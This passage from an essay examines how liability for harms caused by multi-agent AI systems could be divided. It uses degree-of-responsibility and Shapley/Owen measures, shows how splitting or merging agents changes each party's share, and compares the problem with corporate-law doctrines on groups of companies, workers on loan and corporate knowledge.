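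Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a party should expect to have, given what it believed or ought to have believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Neither measure covers a party's intentions or alternatives, which Chockler and Halpern agree are necessary for moral responsibility.

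The degree of responsibility can depend on how someone describes the events, even when nobody disputes who took part. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If the description includes only who threw, Suzy and Billy each have a degree of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy has a degree of 0, and Suzy has a degree of 1, or 1/2 if we rule out the possibility that Billy's accurate throw could have missed. Chockler and Halpern remark that the choice of variables may not be obvious. Deciding which components of an AI organization make up one agent is a choice of this kind.

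### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the proceeds of joint work. Imagine that the parties join one at a time in a random order, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For n parties:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(parties before i, together with i) − v(parties before i)]

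The function v gives what a group can achieve by itself. For a harm, we can set v to 1 if the group's acts would have been enough to cause it and 0 if not. In each order in which the parties can be added to the group, one party's arrival raises v from 0 to 1. A party's share is the fraction of orders in which its arrival does this. The shares add up to 1, so multiplying each share by the loss gives the amount that party owes.

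*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) compares the two measures. The degree is meant for comparing different cases, while a Shapley share compares the parties within one case. In the paper's three-player example, one player belongs to both of the smallest responsible groups, but all three have a degree of 1/2, which does not reflect that player's special position. A payment system with the same structure would release money if a senior agent approves or if two junior agents both do. When all three approve, each has a degree of 1/2, but the senior agent's Shapley share is 2/3 and each junior agent's is 1/6.

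### The three-approver example

Three AI agents, A, B and C, check a payment that needs two approvals. All three approve it, and the company loses $300,000.

Suppose an investigator counts the agents separately. A's approval would have been decisive if one other agent had refused, so k is 1 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same goes for B and C. To calculate the Shapley value, the investigator considers the six orders in which the agents could approve. The harm occurs at the second approval, and each agent is second in two of the orders, so each has a share of 1/3, or $100,000.

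Now suppose that a boundary-detection method counts A and B as one individual, AB, with two votes. If AB had refused, C's vote would not have been enough, so AB has a degree of 1. C has a degree of 0 because AB's two votes settle the outcome whatever C does. The Shapley shares are also 1 and 0, since AB brings about the harm whether it joins first or last. AB owes $300,000 and C owes nothing, although C did the same thing as before.

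C's degree is zero only if AB always votes as a block. If AB could have cast one vote for the payment and one against, C's approval would have been decisive in that case, and C's degree would be 1/2 again. An investigator who merges A and B therefore has to decide whether they could have disagreed.

If the payment had needed all three approvals, the harm would have happened only once the last approval was given. Three separate agents would each have a Shapley share of 1/3, so A and B would owe $200,000 between them. If A and B are one individual, AB, only two parties remain. Each has a share of 1/2, so AB would owe $150,000.

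| Approvals needed | Parties | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share | A and B owe | C owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A, B, C | 1/2 each | 1/3 each | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Two | AB, C | AB 1, C 0 | AB 1, C 0 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Three | A, B, C | 1 each | 1/3 each | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Three | AB, C | 1 each | 1/2 each | $150,000 | $150,000 |

Merging A and B raises their combined bill by $100,000 under the two-approval rule and lowers it by $50,000 under the three-approval rule. C's bill changes in the opposite direction each time. The degree of responsibility is more stable when all three approvals are necessary, because every party is decisive however an investigator groups them.

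### Groups inside groups

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, adapts the Shapley value to parties that belong to groups. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes how each group first receives a Shapley value as if it were a single player, then divides that value among its members. One can get the same result by averaging each party's marginal contribution over only the orders in which the members of each group join one after another.

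Suppose a manager, a coder and the coder's two subagents on a software team all had to act for some harm to occur. If they are four separate parties, each has a 1/4 share of the responsibility. If the coder and its subagents form a group, the manager has 1/2 and the other three have 1/6 each. If the two subagents also form a smaller group within that group, the coder has 1/4 and each subagent has 1/8. The Owen value can thus handle individuals nested inside other individuals, provided someone specifies the nesting. The manager may still object that its share doubled because of a grouping it does not belong to.

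The Owen value takes the grouping as an input, so it cannot be used to choose between rival groupings. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025), which applies Owen's two-level model to voting, defines a voting game with groups by its players, its winning combinations and a partition of the players. Suppose that three identical approvers work under the two-approval rule, and that a detector's best grouping is a pair and a single agent. By symmetry, all three ways of choosing the pair score equally well. Approver C's Owen share is 0 if C is the single agent and 1/2 if C is in the pair. One could average over the three partitions, but that choice would need its own defense.

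Responsibility is harder to divide when groups overlap. Suppose B belongs to both AB and BC. The Owen value cannot be applied, because its formula requires each agent to belong to exactly one group. The two groups' votes also add up to four, although the agents cast only three. And we cannot coherently ask what would have happened if AB had refused while BC approved, because B would have had to do both.

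Assigning B to only one group removes the overlap. If B instead receives a share through each group, AB and BC each get 1/2 under the two-approval rule. Dividing each group's share equally then gives A and C 1/4 each and B 1/2, so B bears twice as much responsibility as A for an identical vote. Perhaps a shared fraud checker deserves the larger share because two teams relied on it, but that is a judgment about its duties, and the overlap alone does not justify it.

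### Choosing the cheapest boundaries

An operator can copy agents, merge them or change the connections between them. If the amount it owes depends on where the boundaries between agents are drawn, it has a reason to choose the boundaries under which it owes least.

Economists have studied a similar problem in voting, where players want larger shares because shares bring power or money. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, examined what happens when a player divides its votes between several identities. In their simplest examples, three players have two votes each and a Shapley share of 1/3 each, and one of them splits into two players with one vote each. The effect depends on the number of votes a decision needs:

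| Votes needed | Share before splitting | Combined share after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When one of n players splits in two, the player's share can grow by a factor of at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2, but it can shrink by a factor of as much as (n + 1)/2. With nine players, the share can fall to a fifth of its original size. Splitting may therefore be more useful for escaping blame than for gaining credit.

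A player's share also depends on how many pieces it splits into. In another of their examples, two players have five votes each and a decision needs six, so each has a share of 1/2. If one splits into two, its combined share rises to 2/3. If it splits into five players with one vote each, its combined share falls to 1/6, and the other player's rises to 5/6. If two vendors' agents had approved the $300,000 payment under these rules, one vendor could have cut its bill from $150,000 to $50,000 by replacing its agent with five that have one vote each, and the other vendor would have paid the rest.

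Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a share-raising split exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, this difficulty offered little protection against such splits. They generated random voting games with 5 to 24 players and tried the possible two-way splits. In over 95.5% of the experiments, they found at least one split that raised the player's share, although in most settings over 70% of the splits lowered it. Aziz and colleagues call the share-lowering splits harmful because the players in their games want power. An operator facing a lawsuit would want to lower its share, and would find a split that does so more easily than one that raises it. The games had random vote weights, so the percentages may not carry over to AI organizations.

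Aziz and colleagues show that when a decision needs everyone's agreement, players who merge always lower their combined share, as A and B did under the three-approval rule. In ordinary majority votes with one vote each, however, *Collusion properties of values* (1994) finds that two players cannot lower their combined Shapley share by letting one of them cast both votes. An operator trying to lower its share would therefore keep its agents separate on a majority panel, but merge them if they form a chain of necessary steps.

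An operator can also reduce its share of the blame by copying its own agent. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes a related "copier attack", in which a player takes part of another's pay by duplicating the other's contribution. Suppose a harm required a false report from agent X and an approval from agent Y, so that each has a Shapley share of 1/2 and a degree of responsibility of 1. Y's operator then adds an identical copy of Y, and either copy's approval is enough. If both approve, X's share rises to 2/3, the two copies have 1/6 each, and Y's operator pays a third of the loss instead of half. Each copy's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2. Yet the second copy makes the system more dangerous, because a false report now has two ways to get through.

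### Whether any sharing rule is proof against this

Van den Brink (2009) proved in *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games* that no sharing rule can meet three reasonable-sounding requirements at once. The rule should divide the whole loss, assign none of it to a party that could never make a difference, and keep two parties' combined share the same if they start acting as one. Economists call the last property collusion neutrality.

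The three-approver example shows why. Under the two-approval rule, if A and B act as one, C can never make a difference, so C must bear none of the loss and A and B must bear all of it. Acting as one does not change A and B's combined share, so C must also bear none of the loss when all three are separate. Applying the same argument to B and C shows that A bears none, and applying it to A and C shows that B bears none. No one then bears any of the loss, which violates the requirement to divide all of it.

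A rule can avoid this problem if one of the requirements is dropped. The Banzhaf value doesn't require the shares to add up to the whole loss. It works like the Shapley value but averages over every combination of the other parties instead of every order. Under the two-approval rule, A, B and C get 1/2 each and a merged AB gets 1, so merging doesn't change the pair's total. But the three separate bills add up to $450,000 for a loss of $300,000. Under the three-approval rule, each agent gets 1/4, and the victim collects only $225,000. If the bills are scaled to match the loss, splitting or merging can again change an agent's total share. Aziz and colleagues used a scaled version and found splits that raised an agent's total share in over 92.5% of their experiments.

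Even the unscaled Banzhaf value is only guaranteed to preserve a party's total when that party divides into two. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example with two parties who are both necessary, so each has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. If one divides into three parts that are all necessary, their values total only 3/8.

Another option is to assign some responsibility to parties that made no difference. Van den Brink shows that equal division satisfies the other two requirements, as do some rules that use weights fixed in advance, whatever the parties later contribute. In *Comparable Axiomatizations of the Myerson Value, the Restricted Banzhaf Value, Hierarchical Outcomes* (2009), van den Brink keeps the list of players fixed, so a colluding pair still counts as two. Equal division offers little help if a detector replaces the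 pair with one individual, because the pair's share under either approval rule then drops from 2/3 to 1/2. Fixed weights do better if a merged individual inherits the weights of its parts, but someone has to set those weights before the harm and justify holding a bystander responsible.

The same paper describes an exception for networks without cycles, where only connected players can cooperate and only neighbors can merge. Some rules then meet versions of all three requirements. An orchestrator and workers that communicate only with it form such a network, but the six-agent ring and a team whose members all email one another do not. The exception also applies only if disconnected agents can achieve nothing together, and approvers who vote independently can.

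Burnat and Davidson reached a similar impossibility result about payment for training data. Suppose two data providers are both necessary for a result worth 1, so each has a Shapley share of 1/2. If one of them registers as two providers and both halves are still necessary, its combined share rises to 2/3, the same numbers as in the three-approval case. So no rule can both pay exact Shapley shares to whatever identities people report and prevent them from profiting by splitting into more identities.

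The proposed remedy is to use evidence to group the reported identities into clusters, then calculate a share for each cluster. In tests with duplicated and near-duplicated data, a cheating provider received 1.74 times its honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times under the clustered version. The remedy depends on good evidence. Comparing the data can reveal duplicates, but detecting a provider who splits a dataset into unrelated halves requires evidence of ownership, such as linked accounts or identity checks.

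With AI agents, clustering by similarity could cause the opposite error. Two competing companies may run identical copies of one model, and the method could merge them into one party. If the clusters come from boundary detection instead, the shares again depend on which partition is chosen when several tie. Burnat and Davidson also calculate that a fee for each identity would limit splitting for profit, but the fee would not discourage an operator from merging agents to reduce its liability.

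Owners and agents can also be counted separately. In *Multi-Player Agents in Cooperative TU-Games*, van den Brink and Dietz (2012) let one owner control several players and define two versions of the Shapley value. One treats all of an owner's players as a block, and the other adds up their individual values. If one company owns A and B under the three-approval rule, it owes 1/2 of the loss as a block and 2/3 as a sum. The company gains nothing by merging its own agents under the block version, but it can change what it owes by allying with C's owner. The reverse is true under the sum version, where merging agents changes what the company owes and an alliance between owners does not. A legislator could choose the version that is unaffected by whichever kind of merger is harder to police. Software agents are much easier to merge than companies, which favors the block version.

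### Which units researchers use for AI agents

Recent research on blame among cooperating AI agents mostly takes the agents as given. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns responsibility to individual players in systems where chance plays a part. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tests methods for finding which agent made a task fail, but its "components" can be either separate agents or modules inside one agent, such as a planner. Under its rules, a checker is to blame if it misses an error it was supposed to catch, even if another component made the error. Blaming the checker would look odd if both components were parts of one individual. Many such tests do not use shares at all. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that they assume one correct set of faulty steps, usually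 a single step.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, calculated shares for working teams of language-model agents. They repeatedly ran teams of four to six agents on planning, office, research and coding tasks, with different agents removed or altered. They compared the Shapley and Owen values with the Myerson value, which takes account of which agents can communicate with each other. The three measures ranked the agents similarly, with average correlations between 0.76 and 1, but gave shares of different sizes. The choice of measure therefore matters less for debugging, where a developer needs only the ranking to decide which agent to fix, than for liability, where the size of the share determines how much is owed. Lu and colleagues calculated all three measures from the same list of agents, which they had fixed by giving each agent a role.

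They also tried removing one agent at a time while the rest of the team stayed in place, which takes less computation. In their office team, two agents had the same role, and the second added nothing to performance. The method gave most of the agents scores near zero, and its rankings agreed poorly with the Shapley rankings. It would also fail in the three-approver example, because removing any one approver leaves two approvals and the payment still goes through. In an organization full of interchangeable copies, every agent could look unimportant to an auditor who used this method.

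One response is to assign responsibility to units smaller than an agent. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions work that estimates responsibility message by message. But a message cannot be held legally liable, so someone still has to add up the results for each party, and the method of adding can make the shares depend on the boundaries again. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) adapts Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility to agents that act repeatedly, and makes it depend partly on how much of a joint cause an agent contributed. Under such a measure, the shares depend on whether two approvals came from one agent or from two.

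Du and Chen (2026) address the adding-up problem more directly in *Audita*, an auditing system for teams of AI agents, robots and people. The author of every message signs it with a cryptographic key. Audita grades each message's part in a harm with a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, then gives each author the highest grade that any of its messages received. An author therefore cannot improve its grade by splitting the same output into more messages. Du and Chen stress that the grades are not shares and need not add up to 1. They also separate causation from fault, so a party is culpable only if it broke a duty and the breach affected the outcome.

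In Audita, a party is whoever holds a signing key. An operator running five copies of a model can make them one party by giving them a shared key, or five by giving each its own. The count is clear to everyone before anything goes wrong, but the operator chooses it by deciding how many keys to give out.

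## How law treats companies inside companies and people who serve two

In Audita, an operator determines how many parties its agents count as by choosing how many signing keys to issue. Business owners have had a similar freedom for more than a century, since they can register one company, or ten, or one that owns the other nine. Workers sometimes serve two employers at once, much as one fraud checker can serve two teams. Judges have therefore had to assign responsibility among organizations that sit inside one another or share workers, and they have rarely done so by looking for one correct set of boundaries.

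### Companies inside companies

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, owe debts and go to court in its own name. *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897) established that a company is separate even from an owner who holds nearly all its shares. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 shares and his wife and children held the other six. When the company failed, its liquidator argued that Salomon should pay its debts because the company was only Salomon under another name. The lower courts agreed, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the company was a separate person and the debts were its own. A method that identified boundaries from behavior might well have led to the lower courts' conclusion, because one man made the decisions.

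Shareholders who have paid for their shares normally owe nothing more, a protection called limited liability. Because companies can own shares too, the protection applies at every level of a corporate group. If a subsidiary cannot pay its debts, its parent company normally loses only what it invested.

Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman explained the use of such boundaries in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000). Company law divides assets into pools, each with its own creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman call this asset partitioning. Limited liability keeps a company's creditors from taking the owners' homes and savings. Company law also keeps the owners' personal creditors from taking the company's assets, so a supplier can assess the company without investigating every shareholder's private debts. Hansmann and Kraakman think this second protection is more essential, because owners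 could negotiate limited liability with each of the company's creditors but could hardly get the consent of everyone to whom any owner might owe money.

A series LLC, a kind of limited liability company that Delaware introduced in 1996, limits liability in a similar way within a single company. An investor with five buildings can put each in its own series, with its own assets and managers. A tenant who wins damages for a fall in one building can then collect only from that building's series. The protection applies only if the company states the arrangement in its founding documents and keeps records that account for each series' assets separately. It is less certain whether a court in a state without such a law must respect these limits.

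### When a parent company pays

Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owner, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. American courts usually do this only if the owner controlled the company almost completely and misused it, for example to commit fraud. English courts are stricter. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), Lord Sumption confined the remedy to cases where someone deliberately uses a company they control to evade an existing legal duty or frustrate its enforcement.

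A parent company can also be liable for its own actions. The US Supreme Court separated the two kinds of liability in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998; FindLaw). CPC, later renamed Bestfoods, set up a wholly owned subsidiary, Ott II, to buy a chemical plant in Michigan. Ott II ran the plant from 1965 to 1972 and polluted the soil and water. By the time the government sued for the cleanup costs, which would reach tens of millions of dollars, Ott II no longer existed.

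The trial judge held CPC liable, mainly because it owned Ott II and controlled its board. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. CPC could be derivatively liable for Ott II's wrongs only if there were grounds to pierce the veil. It could be directly liable if it had itself operated the plant, in particular by managing waste disposal or decisions about environmental rules. The statute makes anyone who operates a polluting plant liable, including, in one of the Court's examples, a saboteur who sneaks in at night to release its poisons. The trial judge should therefore have examined CPC's relationship with the plant rather than with Ott II.

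Several people held posts in both companies. The Court followed the presumption that such people "change hats" and act for the subsidiary when they do the subsidiary's work. The presumption weakens as their conduct departs from normal business practice, and it is weakest when they harm the subsidiary to benefit the parent. One official, G.R.D. Williams, worked only for CPC but issued directives about how Ott II should answer environmental regulators. The presumption didn't cover Williams, so the Court sent the case back to have Williams's role examined more closely.

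Direct liability is useful for AI organizations because a court can often establish it without deciding which agents form a unit. Suppose a subsidiary supplies agent 2 in the six-agent example, and an engineer who works only for the parent removes agent 2's check for fraud warnings. The parent could be liable for removing that check, whether agent 2 belongs with agent 1 or agent 3. If the parent had only approved budgets and set general policies, *Bestfoods* suggests it would have done no more than an owner normally does.

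### Several companies as one undertaking

European Union competition law gives less weight to registration. It applies to an "undertaking", which the EU's Court of Justice defines as an economic unit, even if it legally consists of several persons. *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009) concerned a fine that the European Commission imposed on the parent company of a Dutch chemical group together with subsidiaries that took part in a cartel in choline chloride, an animal-feed additive. The Court presumed that a parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares actually exercises decisive influence over it, so the two form one undertaking. The parent can rebut the presumption by showing that the subsidiary decided for itself how to act in the market.

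Counting a group as one undertaking can raise the maximum fine, which is 10% of the undertaking's annual turnover. If a subsidiary with a turnover of €50 million belongs to a group with a turnover of €5 billion, the limit rises from €5 million to €500 million. But an undertaking has no bank account, so the Commission must name the companies that will pay. The Commission can therefore find that one unit broke the rules and make several legal persons liable for the fine.

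In *Sumal* (2021), a Spanish company that had acquired two trucks from Mercedes-Benz's Spanish subsidiary relied on the same concept to sue the subsidiary over the conduct of its parent, Daimler. The Commission had found that Daimler took part in a truck cartel, but its decision did not name the subsidiary. The Court allowed the claim as long as parent and subsidiary formed one economic unit and the subsidiary's business had a concrete link to the cartel, such as selling the products whose prices the cartel had fixed.

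The Court added that the parent of a conglomerate may belong to several economic units, each consisting of the parent and the subsidiaries in one line of business. A parent that sells trucks through one subsidiary and insurance through another could form one unit with the truck seller and another with the insurer. This arrangement isn't a partition, since the parent is in both groups. The Court doesn't need one, because a claim about trucks concerns only the truck business.

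### Workers who serve two employers

An employer is normally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. Lawyers call this vicarious liability or, especially in the United States, *respondeat superior*. The rule is harder to apply when one employer lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbor board hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The hire contract described the driver as the stevedores' employee, but that did not determine whom the injured man could sue. The House of Lords held the board liable because the stevedores could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane.

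In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that two employers can both be vicariously liable for the same worker's negligence. English lawyers had long assumed that only one could be. A fitter's assistant, on loan to another firm, crawled through some ducting, broke a sprinkler and flooded a factory. Both the usual employer and the borrowing firm had been entitled to stop the assistant's foolish shortcut, so the court held both liable and divided the cost equally.

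American wage law has a similar idea called joint employment. If a cook works 30 hours a week at one restaurant and 20 at another, and the owners run the two together closely enough, the hours count as one 50-hour week and the cook is entitled to overtime for ten of them. The two jobs may still count as separate for other purposes, such as deciding which restaurant pays for the cook's mistakes.

The agents in the six-agent ring resemble workers on loan. Each vendor maintains its agent's model, while the company that uses the agents gives them instructions and access to the payment system. Either might have been able to prevent a careless release, so a court following *Viasystems* could hold both liable. But vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, and O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that AI agents cannot strictly commit one because the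 law places no duties on them. O'Keefe proposes giving them duties without necessarily giving them rights, and expects that courts may then need doctrines for when several instances of a model count as the same actor. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, also uses the law of agency, which governs people who act on others' behalf, and asks whether an AI agent may delegate its work to other agents, in which case an agent could be on loan several times over.

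Lending also offers a way to think about a fraud checker that serves a payments team and a refunds team, if the teams belong to different companies. When the checker makes a mistake, a court could look at whose task it was performing, as the Supreme Court did with officers who served two companies. The checker's knowledge is harder to assign to one company, because the checker keeps its memory when it changes tasks.

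An English court faced that problem in *Re Hampshire Land* (1896). A company borrowed money from a building society without proper authority from its shareholders. The same man was secretary of both and knew about the defect, but the court did not treat his knowledge as the society's. It would have counted as the society's only if he had a duty to pass it on and a duty to receive it on the society's behalf. By the same reasoning, a warning that the checker stored while handling refunds would count as the payments company's knowledge only if the checker's job included using such warnings when it checked payments. An auditor could settle that from the checker's instructions and permissions without assigning the checker to either team.

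### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Many offenses and contract terms depend on what a company knew or intended, but a company has no mind. In criminal cases, English courts traditionally looked for a "directing mind and will", someone senior enough for their state of mind to count as the company's. The leading case, the House of Lords' *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), involved a division of labor much like that between agents 1 and 2.

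A poster at a Tesco store advertised washing powder at a shilling off. When the reduced packs ran out, an assistant put full-price packs on the shelf and did not tell the manager, who recorded "all special offers O.K." without checking the shelf. The store charged a pensioner the full price, and the local inspector prosecuted Tesco for misleading customers. Tesco could be convicted even if it did not know about the mistake, but it had a defense if someone else was at fault and the company itself had taken every reasonable care.

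The prosecution argued that a company's brain is spread over many people, including the manager of a store with 60 staff. The judges disagreed, and Lord Reid said that normally only the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers act *as* the company, along with anyone to whom the board has given full discretion. The manager was one of several hundred, with a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director between him and the board. The judges therefore did not attribute his carelessness to Tesco, and the company won.

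The prosecution had warned that this would create "one law for the rich and another for the poor", since an owner who ran a single shop could not have blamed the manager. More than fifty years later, the British government made a similar complaint in a factsheet on its *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025). It said that small firms were easier to prosecute because one or two directors oversaw everything, whereas large companies spread their directing minds across different functions.

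Parliament has since made large companies easier to convict. A 2023 act made companies liable for economic crimes, such as fraud and bribery, that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the new act extends this liability to every criminal offense from 29 June 2026. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of an organization's activities. That could include regional managers and heads of department. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions (Hargreaves, *Section 250*, 2026). Prosecutors can also still use the directing-mind test, according to Mondaq. It is uncertain how far down a company the new test reaches, since prosecutors had brought no case under the 2023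 version by May 2026.

The reform does little to address cases where knowledge is divided between people, and even less to address AI agents. Watson Farley & Williams' *Corporate Crime* (2026) quotes a definition that requires a senior manager to be "an individual", which in a British statute ordinarily means a human being. The manager must also commit the whole offense. If one manager knows about a fraud and another innocently makes the payment, neither has committed an offense that can be attributed to the company.

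In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by presenting several checks at once, each for less than the limit, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if several employees each knew a different part of what the law required, the bank knew all of it. A federal appeals court approved this instruction. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not be able to plead ignorance as a result.

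Critics think lawyers have read too much into the case. In *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that it was about willful blindness, since the bank's staff had disregarded clear signs that they should file reports. In 2010 another federal appeals court rejected a pooled-knowledge instruction in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, a case about false claims for government money. Such an instruction allows a jury to decide that a company knew its claims were false even if nobody in it knew.

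English judges had resisted pooling different people's knowledge much earlier. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1951), the owner of a bungalow knew about its past foundation repairs. The owner's agent, who did not know about them, assured the buyer that lenders would accept the bungalow as security. The trial judge, Patrick Devlin, held that two innocent states of mind do not add up to a dishonest one.

Pooling would also be hard to reconcile with a common safety measure. *Artificial Organisations* recommends separating AI agents' duties by limiting the information each can access. Under a pooled test, an operator that followed this advice would count as knowing everything its agents knew, even though it had deliberately prevented them from combining that information. The appeals court's worry about evasion applies to operators that divide information to avoid knowledge. To distinguish them from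 operators that do so for safety, an auditor would need evidence of why the information was divided.

We can apply both tests to agents 1 and 2 only if we assume that information in an AI agent's context can count as a company's knowledge. Under the directing-mind test, the company whose payments the six agents handle did not knowingly release the $600,000, because agent 1 made the discovery and does not run the company. Under the pooled test, the company did knowingly release the money, because the test combines agent 1's knowledge with agent 2's payment.

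The two tests give different results, but neither result depends on which of the five tied partitions is used. The company has the same directors under all of them, and its agents' combined knowledge is the same.

Delegation could make the partition matter again. Lord Reid accepted that a board can put a delegate in its place, although he had living people in mind. Suppose a court extended this to AI, and a board gave the whole ring full discretion over payments. With a human delegate, the court looks to that person's mind. With the ring, it would have to decide whether the delegate knew about the fraud when one part knew and another paid. If the court pooled knowledge within detected individuals, the answer would depend on the partition.

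### Choosing an attribution rule by its purpose

The Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995) offers a way to choose between such tests. The Privy Council is a court in London that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, which then included New Zealand. Koo and Ng, two investment managers employed by Meridian in Hong Kong, used money under Meridian's management to finance the purchase of 49% of a New Zealand company. They and their associates planned to get hold of that company's cash. New Zealand law required anyone who knew they had become a substantial shareholder to give notice. Meridian gave none, and its board knew nothing about the shares.

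The New Zealand Court of Appeal had held that Koo was Meridian's directing mind. The Privy Council reached the same result without relying on that finding. It held that under this particular law, a company knows about a shareholding when the person who acquired it with the company's authority knows. The law was meant to get information to the market quickly. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could delay disclosure by paying little attention to what its investment managers bought.

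Lord Hoffmann, writing for the Privy Council, denied that a company exists apart from the rules that attribute acts to it, or that it has a real state of mind for judges to discover. A judge starts with the company's constitution and company law, under which a board resolution, for instance, counts as the company's act. The judge then applies the general rules of agency and vicarious liability. If these rules don't work for a law that legislators meant to cover companies, the judge must create a special attribution rule, guided by the law's wording, content and policy. According to a lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), the opinion ended the special status of the "directing mind and will" formula, which had been influential for eighty years.

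A court can even treat a company and its director as one for part of a lawsuit and as separate for another part. *Jetivia SA and another v Bilta (UK) Limited (in liquidation) and others* (2015), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned an alleged tax fraud that left a company, Bilta, owing more than £38 million. Bilta's liquidators sued its two directors and their alleged accomplices. The alleged accomplices argued that the directors' knowledge was Bilta's knowledge, so Bilta had taken part in the fraud and could not sue over it. All seven judges rejected this defense.

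Lord Mance explained that a director's duty to a company would be worthless if the director's own wrongdoing counted as the company's consent. Yet Bilta could still attribute the directors' acts to itself for the purpose of showing that they had bound it to pay the tax, since that was how it had suffered the loss.

A law's purpose can help judges decide whose state of mind counts as a company's, but only within limits, as a pollution case against the St Regis paper company showed. According to the judgment, in a collection kept by the United Nations Environment Programme, a judge used *Meridian* to treat a waste manager's state of mind as the company's. The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in 2011 because the charge required an intention to falsify records and the manager was not a directing mind of the company. Other offenses in the same regulations required no intention, so the regulations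 could be effective without a special attribution rule.

We can apply the same approach to the company that uses agents 1 and 2. The four rules below are invented, but each resembles a real kind of rule:

| Rule | Purpose | Whose information counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and businesses must promptly report suspected fraud | To alert the authorities | Whoever has the job of screening accounts, here agent 1 | The duty begins when agent 1 learns of the fraud |
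| It is a serious crime to help a fraud knowingly | To punish a deliberate choice | A responsible person who both knew and took part | No crime by the company |
| A business must refund customers for fraudulent payments | To place the loss on whoever runs the system | Nobody's | The company pays |
| An insurance policy excludes losses that the company causes knowingly | To stop the company from causing a loss in order to claim | The people who control the company | The insurer pays |

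The company counts as knowing that the payment is fraudulent under some rules but not others. None of the four results depends on whether agents 1 and 2 form one individual. Someone could dispute the third column, for instance by arguing that the insurance exclusion should also cover reckless use of AI. That dispute would be about the purpose of insurance, and a better boundary detector would not help settle it.

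### Why responsibility may not need one true partition

These cases support an argument against waiting for a settled count of agents:

1. A party is legally responsible only under some particular rule, such as a ban on cartels or a duty to pay overtime.
2. Whose acts and knowledge count as that party's own depends on the purpose of the rule.
3. Rules have different purposes, so the same body can be one party under one rule and several under another.
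4. To decide a claim, a court needs to know only who the parties are under the rules that apply to it.

Courts can therefore assign responsibility without a partition that is correct for every rule.

The third premise describes ordinary practice. A parent and subsidiary may count as a single undertaking when the Commission sets a fine, but a supplier with an unpaid invoice must normally collect from the company that placed the order. Neither answer is treated as a mistake about how many companies exist.

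The second premise is more controversial, because a rule's purpose can be hard to predict. The judges in *Bilta* agreed on the result but not on how to reach it. Lord Sumption preferred general attribution rules with an exception for claims about breach of duty, whereas Lord Mance thought the exception only complicated matters. Vendors and insurers need to know their risks before anything goes wrong, and they can judge those risks better from a fixed rule than from a purpose. Predictability is especially important in criminal law, where people should be able to find out beforehand what counts as a crime.

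Even if all four premises are true, a rule's purpose may not identify the parties. It often can identify them in the six-agent ring, because a court can use facts the detector leaves out, such as which vendor promised to screen accounts. Such a fact lets the court choose between the tied options for one claim, but it doesn't show where one individual ends and another begins.

A rule's purpose does not always settle how many agents to count. A law might impose a penalty of $100,000 on "each AI agent involved" in a fraudulent payment and make the operator pay. If agents 1 and 2 form one individual, the operator owes $100,000, and if they belong to two, it owes $200,000. Either sum could deter fraud. A penalty for each fraudulent payment would avoid the problem, which is a reason to write laws that do not count agents.

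### Where the comparison with companies breaks down

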